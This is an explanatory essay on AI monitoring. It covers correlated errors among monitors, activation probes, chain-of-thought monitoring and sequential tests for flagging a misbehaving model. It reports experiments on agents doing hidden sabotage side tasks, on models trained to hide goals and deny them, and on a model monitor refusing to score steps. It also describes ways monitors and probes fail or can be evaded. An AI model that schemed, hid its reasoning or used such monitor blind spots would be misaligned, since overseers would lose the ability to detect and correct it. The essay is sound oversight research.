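Software engineers met the problem of shared mistakes in the 1970s and 1980s, when some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, the versions run side by side and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two of them should rarely fail on the same input.

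Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope was too optimistic. They imagined a population of programmers who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose versions fail on input x. If a company picks two versions at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

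If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so the versions will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet or share any code.

The same mathematics applies to monitors. Suppose 5% of innocent sessions are large clean-up jobs, and each monitor flags a random 20% of those and no other innocent sessions. Each monitor then has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two monitors both flag 5% × 20% × 20% of innocent sessions, or 0.2%, the rate that brought precision down to 29%. Three monitors all flag 0.04%, which is 400 times the rate if their false alarms were independent across all innocent sessions, even though they flag each clean-up job independently of one another.

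When monitors find the same cases hard, a majority vote can miss more than one monitor alone. Suppose each of three monitors misses 80% of one subtle kind of sabotage and catches everything else. If this kind makes up 12.5% of bad sessions, each monitor misses 10% of bad sessions overall. If all their misses were independent, a rule that flags a session after two alarms would miss only 2.8% of bad sessions. If their misses are independent only within the subtle kind, the rule misses 11.2%, because at least two of the three monitors miss about 90% of the subtle cases.

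Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

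Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Working at different universities did little to stop programmers from making the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred in programs from both universities. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs that a program from Virginia failed on, although the two programmers had probably never met. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees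 as well as zero.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that one program failed on about 700 inputs on average, while two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, that second figure would have been below one. The second program was therefore far less valuable than it would have been under independence, but it still avoided about 98% of the first one's failures. Some pairs did much better than average and others much worse, such as the pair with 323 shared failures.

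The experiment used one small program and student programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

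One response is to make the versions differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop by different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. With two methods, the variance of θ is replaced by the covariance between their difficulty functions, which can be zero or negative. If one type of monitor raises false alarms only on clean-up jobs and another only on network tests, both can raise a false alarm only in a session that contains both activities. It is therefore better to choose monitors that tend to err on different sessions than to rely on monitors having different makers.

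### Common causes set a ceiling

A common cause can make every source fail at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Suppose 0.1% of innocent sessions look so much like attacks that every monitor flags them. Requiring more monitors to agree can't push the joint false-alarm rate below 0.1%, so a unanimous alarm can't have a likelihood ratio above 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, at most 9% of unanimous alarms would be correct.

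In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to research on whether an AI system is safe. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten might depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model always passes each of ten tests and an unsafe one passes each with a probability of 50%. If the tests are independent, passing all ten has a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of safety. If there is also a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case an unsafe model passes them all, the likelihood ratio falls to just under 10. Further tests based on the same theory cannot raise it above 10.

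Bowkis and colleagues give three causes of such dependence. AI systems that do the research may share weights, training data and training methods, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share assumptions. They also warn that a group of results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose three monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and each pair flags the same innocent session 1 time in 10,000, as independence predicts. Checking every pair would reveal no correlation. But if the third monitor also flags every innocent session that any two flag, all three flag 1 innocent session in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million under independence.

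Dependence can also appear suddenly, for example when several tests rely on models lacking an ability and a new model acquires it. A system that is aware of its monitors may also make their misses coincide by choosing misbehaviour that all of them miss.

### Shared errors among language models

Most text monitors are language models, so an operator might hope to gain independence by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar such models' mistakes are. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

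On Helm, the average pair gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both models got wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

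Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who chooses the two most accurate models from different companies could therefore get a pair with unusually similar mistakes.

Some of this similarity may come from errors in the test's answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The same problem could affect a third part of the study, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured errors as differences from human ratings, so an unusual human rating would look like an error shared by all the models.

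Their measure also doesn't transfer directly to monitors, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a yes/no monitor can be wrong about a session in only one way. The relevant measure for monitors is how often two monitors are wrong about the same session.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that is closer to what an operator needs. It starts from an earlier one called error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, then allows for chance:

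error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree in this sense on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. For plain yes/no verdicts, it reduces to error consistency. The two monitors that shared 20% of their false alarms would score 0.19 on innocent sessions, so even a low score deserves attention when errors are rare.

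Goel and colleagues then tested whether models that judge other models favour similar ones. Nine judges marked other models' written answers to difficult questions, using only their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the marks and CAPA. This is partly because more accurate models also tend to resemble the judges, but after allowing for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

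A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, which is a separate danger from two monitors failing together. If the agent mistakes faulty code for correct code, a similar monitor may do so for the same reason.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. More capable models have been released since both studies, but the trend gives no reason to expect their mistakes to be more independent.

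A more recent paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), measures error in a way that makes models' mistakes look more closely related than they are. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes/no questions about world events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors. For example, if half the answers are yes and two forecasters independently give random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86.

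So the 0.77 correlation doesn't measure how far the models' mistakes depend on each other once the outcome is known. Measuring that would require calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. But all three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is another sign of shared error.

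### Choosing a second monitor

Monitors can disagree often because they are inaccurate, so choosing the pair that disagrees most is a poor way to avoid shared mistakes. Suppose two monitors are independent, and a session counts as caught if either monitor flags it. If each monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, they disagree on 18% of them and together catch 99%. If each catches only 50%, they disagree on half of the bad sessions but together catch only 75%. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that the average agreement between monitors hardly predicts how much a panel of them gains over its best member.

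The operator needs to know how the second monitor performs on the sessions that the first gets wrong. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of bad sessions, and the operator reviews any session that either monitor flags. Candidate A for the second monitor catches 90% of all bad sessions but only 30% of those that the first misses, so the pair catches 93%. Candidate B catches only 60% of all bad sessions but 70% of those that the first misses, so the pair catches 97%. If both candidates add the same number of false alarms, the operator should choose B, even though it catches fewer bad sessions when tested alone.

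## Evidence from inside the model: activations and written reasoning

An operator who wants a second monitor can use other evidence that the monitored model produces as it works, instead of having another language model read the same record. A probe can read the model's activations, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Either might reveal misbehaviour that the actions alone don't. But both come from the monitored model, so neither is as separate from its actions as, say, a complaint from a user.

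### How a probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, and for each token every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. To find the weights, researchers run the model on transcripts labelled as bad or innocent. A fitting program then adjusts the weights until bad transcripts score high and innocent ones low. The language model doesn't change. The score is a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds that a transcript is bad. The operator sets a threshold for it, as for any other monitor.

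Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores a response as the model writes it is harder to train, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, because one of the two exchanges is labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, and in training they gave the most weight to the passages the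 probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Training then doesn't penalise a low score on the shared paragraph, but it heavily penalises a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Each change reduced misses, and the two together worked best.

### What activations add to the text

In principle, activations add no information to the full text a model processed and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by its training), because anyone who has both can recompute the activations. Adding activations therefore can't raise the limit that the text and weights set on how accurately misbehaviour can be detected.

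A probe can still supply evidence that a text monitor lacks. The monitor may not receive the agent's instructions or reasoning, both of which the agent has processed. The monitor also doesn't have the agent's weights. When two models write the same sentence, one truthfully and the other not, the difference lies entirely in their weights.

A text monitor may have all the relevant text and still use it badly. To answer a difficult chemistry question, for example, the monitored model has to work out what the question means. A probe can use that interpretation from the model's activations, while a small text classifier has to interpret the question itself and may fail. In this case the probe makes better use of evidence already in the text, so a better text monitor could in theory match it.

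The two kinds of monitor also go wrong for different reasons. A text monitor tends to raise a false alarm when innocent text resembles misbehaviour, whereas a probe does so when the activations resemble those from the examples of misbehaviour it was trained on, possibly for an unrelated reason. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a single typing error rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, compared with about 35 degrees between the activations at the end of two different prompts. But a language-model judge rated the user's intent as preserved in 94.6% of cases, so typing errors would probably affect a text monitor less.

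A probe and a text classifier can still make correlated errors if they share training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same exchanges as their text classifiers, and took the probe's labels from another text classifier. If those labels are consistently wrong about some topic, the probe can learn the mistake.

### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

The fullest test of the combination comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, a "small" one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one about a third of its size.

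The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information out of a model. None of these people's exchanges had been used in training. The researchers set thresholds so that each monitor, and each pair of monitors, would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Otherwise, a pair could have looked better just by refusing more.

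To combine two monitors, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of their logits:

combined logit = α × first logit + (1 − α) × second logit

With α at 0.5, the combined score is half the sum of the logits, and it flags the same exchanges as the sum would if the threshold is also halved. If the logits were well calibrated and the monitors conditionally independent, equal weighting would therefore match the best rule, which adds log likelihood ratios.

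The probe alone let through fewer harmful answers than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one. Averaging the probe with the small classifier worked best, substantially beating either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

The errors of the probe and the small classifier also overlapped less than those of the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is higher when two monitors rank the same exchanges in a more similar order. They concluded that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't, which fits the improvement from combining them. But they calculated the correlation only on attempts to obtain harmful information, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same innocent conversations.

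The result is also encouraging because the probe was nearly as good as the small classifier and still made noticeably different errors. Jha found that text monitors differ most when they are weak and become more alike as they get good enough to deploy, so combining the better ones helps less. A monitor that reads another kind of evidence may continue to make different errors even when it performs well.

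The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose α for each pair to minimise misses on the test set. Setting α to 0 or 1 uses only one of the two monitors, so a pair tuned this way can't do worse on that set than the better monitor alone, even if the other is useless. But equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the small classifier, so tuning can't explain much of that pair's advantage. Gao avoids the problem by fitting the combination to scores on examples that the separate monitors weren't trained on, and by keeping related examples together so that near-copies don't appear in both the training and test data.

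### The system on live traffic

Anthropic's final system is a cascade. A probe reads every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −4. The final logit is 1.65 − 1.80, or −0.15. If the threshold for refusal were 0, the exchange would narrowly avoid refusal, whereas the probe's score alone would have triggered one.

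Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which it scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for the classifier to check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. It would therefore have allowed more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged. Refusing all of them on the probe's score alone would have made the system unusable.

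Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, so it includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, instead describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Under the first definition, false alarms affected at most 0.05% of the traffic, but without labels for that traffic, nobody can calculate the precision or the detection rate.

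Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop from the refusal rate of its first system. The earlier figure, 0.38%, comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That amounts to 19 extra refusals, and it isn't the same measure as the share of all traffic refused. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of four systems gives a more modest picture:

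| System | Live traffic refused | Serious failures found | Attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

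A serious failure here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The system with the probe had the lowest rate of these failures, but both of the middle systems had lower refusal rates.

One failure is also too few to show that the last system is safer. At the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and some of the questions changed between campaigns. The live figures do show a large saving in compute. The evidence that a probe and a text classifier catch more together comes from the earlier test, where every combination was tested on the same exchanges at a matched refusal rate.

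All of this concerns people misusing models. Such misuse is usually visible in the exchange itself, and Cunningham and colleagues had language models read the answers and decide which were harmful. An agent that deceives its user may leave no such evidence in the text, so a probe might add more in that case than it did here, or it might detect nothing.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested probes on that kind of misbehaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained the probes to recognise "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. In most, the model gives an answer, is then asked a simple question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and replies either truly or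 falsely. The rest include deception games and assistants that misreport what their tools returned. An audit estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

They compared four types of probe:

- an average of linear probes, one for each of six layers, all reading a single token
- the same arrangement with small neural networks in place of the linear probes
- a probe called EFC, which combines the six layers and uses the average of the activations over many tokens and how they vary together
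- an "axial" probe, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that looks for patterns across both tokens and layers

For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, the linear version has about 25,000 adjustable numbers and the axial probe has about 7.3 million.

Nearly all of the training data was simple conversation, but the most important tests used agents. The agents had an ordinary task and, in some sessions, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The suspicion score for that step was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

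On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, where agents administer computer systems and the side tasks include leaking passwords, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Those gaps look trivial, but at a 1% false-alarm rate on BashArena they were not:

| Monitored agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as text monitor: AUROC | Claude Haiku 5.5: detection | EFC probe: AUROC | EFC probe: detection |
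|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97.6% | 35% | 98.0% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 96.7% | 51% | 97.2% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.7% | 48% | 99.1% | 92% |

These figures are shares of the steps from the first step of the side task onwards, so a monitor can miss a step and still catch the session. Some text monitors did better than Haiku. Kimi K3, for example, caught 76% of the steps when monitoring its own sessions.

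The comparison partly favoured the probes. On BashArena, the researchers used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general one produced false alarms in long sessions. For Qwen, the specific question raised every probe's AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points. With the general question, the EFC probe would probably have scored below Haiku. An operator who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't choose a question to match it.

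The text monitors also did not receive the system prompt that told the agent to carry out the side task. The agent did, so its activations may have reflected the instruction. Steps before the side task began counted as innocent, which limits how much this could have helped the probe. Still, an agent that misbehaves without instructions might be harder to detect.

Some commercial models were poor monitors because they refused to score some steps. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to score about half of the side-task steps in Qwen's SHADE-Arena sessions and about 5% of other steps. When the researchers counted refusals as alarms, Opus couldn't meet a 1% false-alarm limit at any threshold. However, one text monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, narrowly beat the probes on Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena sessions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 65.1% of side-task steps, while the EFC probe caught 64.5%.

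### Telling apart identical denials

Models with hidden goals provide the clearest case of a probe using evidence that text lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. In one test, two models both denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing a text monitor could use to tell the true denials from the false ones. The axial probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

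That was one of the better results. The probe's AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. A much simpler method compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. It did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. The models did contain hidden information about lying, but extracting it didn't always require a sophisticated probe.

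The information also wasn't always present in the activations. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no better than flagging sessions at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model takes on a persona that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. A developer who questions a model in one setting could therefore miss a goal that is active only in another.

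In a further test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. The researchers assumed that the operator could use only Chinese models as text monitors, and that these might repeat the same falsehoods. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers as true or false by reading their text, so an operator with access to a model trained elsewhere could have caught these falsehoods without a probe.

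Hollinsworth and colleagues' main results compare probes with text monitors but do not combine them, so their figures give only a range for how well a combination would perform. If an operator flagged a step in Qwen's BashArena sessions whenever either the probe or Haiku did, the detection rate would be at least 73%, which is the probe's rate alone. It would be about 82% if the two missed steps independently, and could reach 100% if they never missed the same step. The false-alarm rate would be between 1% and 2%. Finding the actual rates would require testing the pair on the same steps, and the data for that test already exist.

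### Where probes go wrong

False alarms are the most obvious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their small text classifier did. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. Their 1% false-alarm rate is per step, and Qwen's innocent BashArena sessions averaged 78 steps. If false alarms fell on steps independently, 54% of innocent sessions would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that figure, but an operator who wants to flag 1% of sessions still needs a much stricter threshold than these tests used.

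Typing errors can make a probe miss malicious requests. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, from its activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added ordinary typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark, with an average of 3.3 character changes per message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed nearly six times as many malicious requests. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, and moving the threshold couldn't restore the original performance.

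A typo changes the activations sharply where it occurs, but within about ten tokens the effect fades to less than 15% of its original size. The probe performed worse because some of the typos were right next to the token it read. When David and colleagues added a short fixed phrase after the user's message and read the activations there, the loss shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Adding typos to the training data reduced the loss only to 3.7 points.

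Averaging over the last 16 tokens also helped, cutting the loss to 0.9 points, but the same probe lost 4.5 points when the researchers put a typo in every second word. The designs in the other two studies have some of this protection, because Anthropic's probe averages over tokens and FAR.AI's probes read the activations after an added question.

Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' performance more than typos did. David and colleagues used 29 datasets, and their probe was more than 99% accurate on new messages from the datasets it had trained on. When they held out a whole dataset and tested on it, accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% across five types of probe, and the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. An operator who tests a probe only on messages like its training data could therefore be badly wrong about its detection rate and about how much it adds to a text monitor. These tests used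 one small model and users' requests, so the results may not carry over to agents. The FAR.AI probes transferred well from conversations to agents on large models, but did far worse on the smallest ones.

### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

An agent that writes down its reasoning may state a plan before carrying it out. If it writes that it will lie to the user to get administrator access, a monitor doesn't have to infer that intention from a harmless-looking request for a password.

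According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if, whenever the model succeeds in a bad action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read. A model can break this condition by reasoning in an illegible or coded way, or by not writing the reasoning down. The condition doesn't cover actions that need no reasoning. For example, an agent can delete a log with one short command, and its written reasoning may not explain why.

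In tests that compare the two, monitors generally learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its final answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only the final answers did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning, alone or with the answers. In one set of tasks, the prompt contained a cue that could sway the answer. With more passes through the layers, one small model's answers sometimes became shorter and stopped explaining the link to the cue, although its reasoning still explained it. These examples were hand-picked, and the paper doesn't treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

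*Telling FIBS* reports a more direct measurement, from a check of its labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 first labelled each step of an agent's session from the action alone, then relabelled a sample of steps, sometimes with the agent's reasoning and sometimes without. Where these and other labels disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 read the whole session and decided the label. On 40 disputed steps from SHADE-Arena, Haiku's original labels matched Opus's in 9 cases, its new labels without the reasoning matched in 12, and its new labels with the reasoning matched in 22.

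Opus had also read the reasoning, which may have biased it towards the labels based on reasoning. Disputed steps were also rare. Across SHADE-Arena, Haiku kept 98.6% of its labels when asked the same question again and 97.3% when it had the reasoning, so the reasoning changed few labels. On BashArena, the reasoning made almost no difference even for disputed steps, with 20 matches against 18.

Written reasoning can also make a monitor too suspicious. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six small and medium-sized open models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. They measured oversensitivity by multiplying the share of outputs the monitor flagged by the share of cases in which the model kept its original answer. This measure reached 54.7% for one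 model, Qwen3-14B, so the monitor must have flagged at least 54.7% of that model's outputs. The cues changed only 20% to 27% of answers on average, so many of these alarms were probably false.

The opposite error also occurred in one of Yang, Wu and colleagues' examples, where a model wrote that it was relying on a cue hidden in the question and the monitor accepted this as a reasonable use of the information. A language model monitor that finds an explanation persuasive may do worse than if it had seen only the actions, whereas a perfect monitor could only gain from the reasoning because it could ignore whatever didn't help.

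Developers can make reasoning easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that further training raised overall monitorability scores in all 27 combinations of training method, model and monitor, though scores fell considerably on some individual tasks. In one example, pressure in its instructions to increase downloads led a model to mislead users about privacy. Before training, two of the three monitors reading the model's reasoning never detected the influence of that pressure in four attempts, and the third detected it once. After training, all three detected it every time.

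But training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning can also teach a model to leave out the parts that would reveal its misbehaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which developers accidentally put this pressure on a model's reasoning, and to evidence that models are becoming more capable without writing any reasoning. This is one of their main arguments for probes, which don't depend on what the model writes.

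### Why two outputs of one model aren't independent

A model produces each action from everything before it, including the reasoning it has just written. Developers want that reasoning to affect the action, because it would otherwise be useless. A model that plans to hide something also has reason to make both look innocent, so a monitor of the reasoning and a monitor of the actions are likely to miss misbehaviour in some of the same sessions.

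Even researchers who study the subject sometimes assume independence. Yang, Wu and colleagues measured how often a model mentioned a cue in its reasoning and how often it did so in its final response, then combined the rates:

overall rate = reasoning rate + response rate − reasoning rate × response rate

This formula is correct only if mentions in the two places are independent. Suppose a model mentions the cue in 60% of its reasoning and 40% of its responses. The formula predicts a mention in at least one place in 76% of cases. But if the model mentions the cue in a response only when it has already done so in its reasoning, the true figure is 60%, and the formula overstates how often there is a mention for a monitor to find.

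Adding a second monitor helps less when both monitors miss the same sessions. Suppose a monitor of reasoning catches 80% of bad sessions and a monitor of actions catches 70%. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 94%. But if the model conceals its purpose in both its reasoning and its actions in 15% of bad sessions, and the misses are independent in the rest, together they catch only 84%. As long as those sessions stay hidden, improving the monitors can't raise the total above 85%.

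A probe could exceed that limit if the activations revealed a purpose that the model had kept out of its writing. But the activations come from the same model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. Suppose an agent mistakes a customer database for a test copy and deletes it. Its written reasoning would describe deleting a test copy, and its activations would show no sign of lying, because the agent believes what it wrote. To catch the mistake, a monitor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a record of which database the command reached.

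## Pooling evidence over many sessions

The monitors described so far judge one session at a time. A deployed model may run thousands of sessions a day, and a tendency to misbehave could leave faint signs in many of them. An operator can therefore ask whether the model tends to misbehave, as well as whether it did so in a particular session.

### Judging the act or judging the system

Suppose 1 in 100 models secretly commits sabotage in 1% of its sessions, and the others never misbehave. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000 for sessions but 1 in 100 for models. Evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to give a 50% chance that a session contains sabotage, but only 99 to give a 50% chance that a model is a saboteur.

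Evidence against a model can also build up over many sessions. The example monitor flags 1% of an innocent model's sessions and about 1.9% of the bad model's, so one alarm is very weak evidence. But over about 1,450 sessions, the bad model sets off about 27 alarms on average, compared with 14 or 15 for an innocent one. If the sessions are independent, 27 alarms would be enough for a likelihood ratio of 99.

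A verdict against the model makes its bad sessions easier to find, although it doesn't identify them. Once the operator knows that this model sabotages 1% of its sessions, the probability that an alarm is correct rises from 0.9% to 48%. A false verdict is also more serious than a false alarm about one session, because it could take the model away from all its users, whereas the false alarm wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

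### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a way to weigh evidence as it arrives, originally for quality control in factories. Applied to a model's sessions, his test works like this:

1. Choose α, the tolerated chance of condemning an innocent system, and β, the tolerated chance of clearing a bad one.
2. After each session, add the log likelihood ratio of its score to a running total that starts at zero.
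3. Condemn the system if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), clear it if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise wait for another session.

The upper bound works because any run of sessions that reaches it is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable from a bad system as from an innocent one. Bad systems reach it with probability about 1 − β, so innocent ones reach it with probability at most about α. The same argument, with the roles of bad and innocent systems swapped, gives the lower bound.

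Take a monitor with a d′ of only 1, which at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 9% of bad sessions. Assume that a bad system shifts the score in every session. The log likelihood ratio of a score x is then x − 0.5, in natural logarithms. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the bounds are 4.5 and −2.3. Here is an invented run:

| Session | Score | Log likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
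| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 5.1 |

The test flags the system as bad after the eighth session, although no single score reached 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The total of 5.1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 164. If 1 in 100 systems is bad, this one now has a 62% chance of being bad. An operator who wants to be surer before withdrawing a model needs a higher bound.

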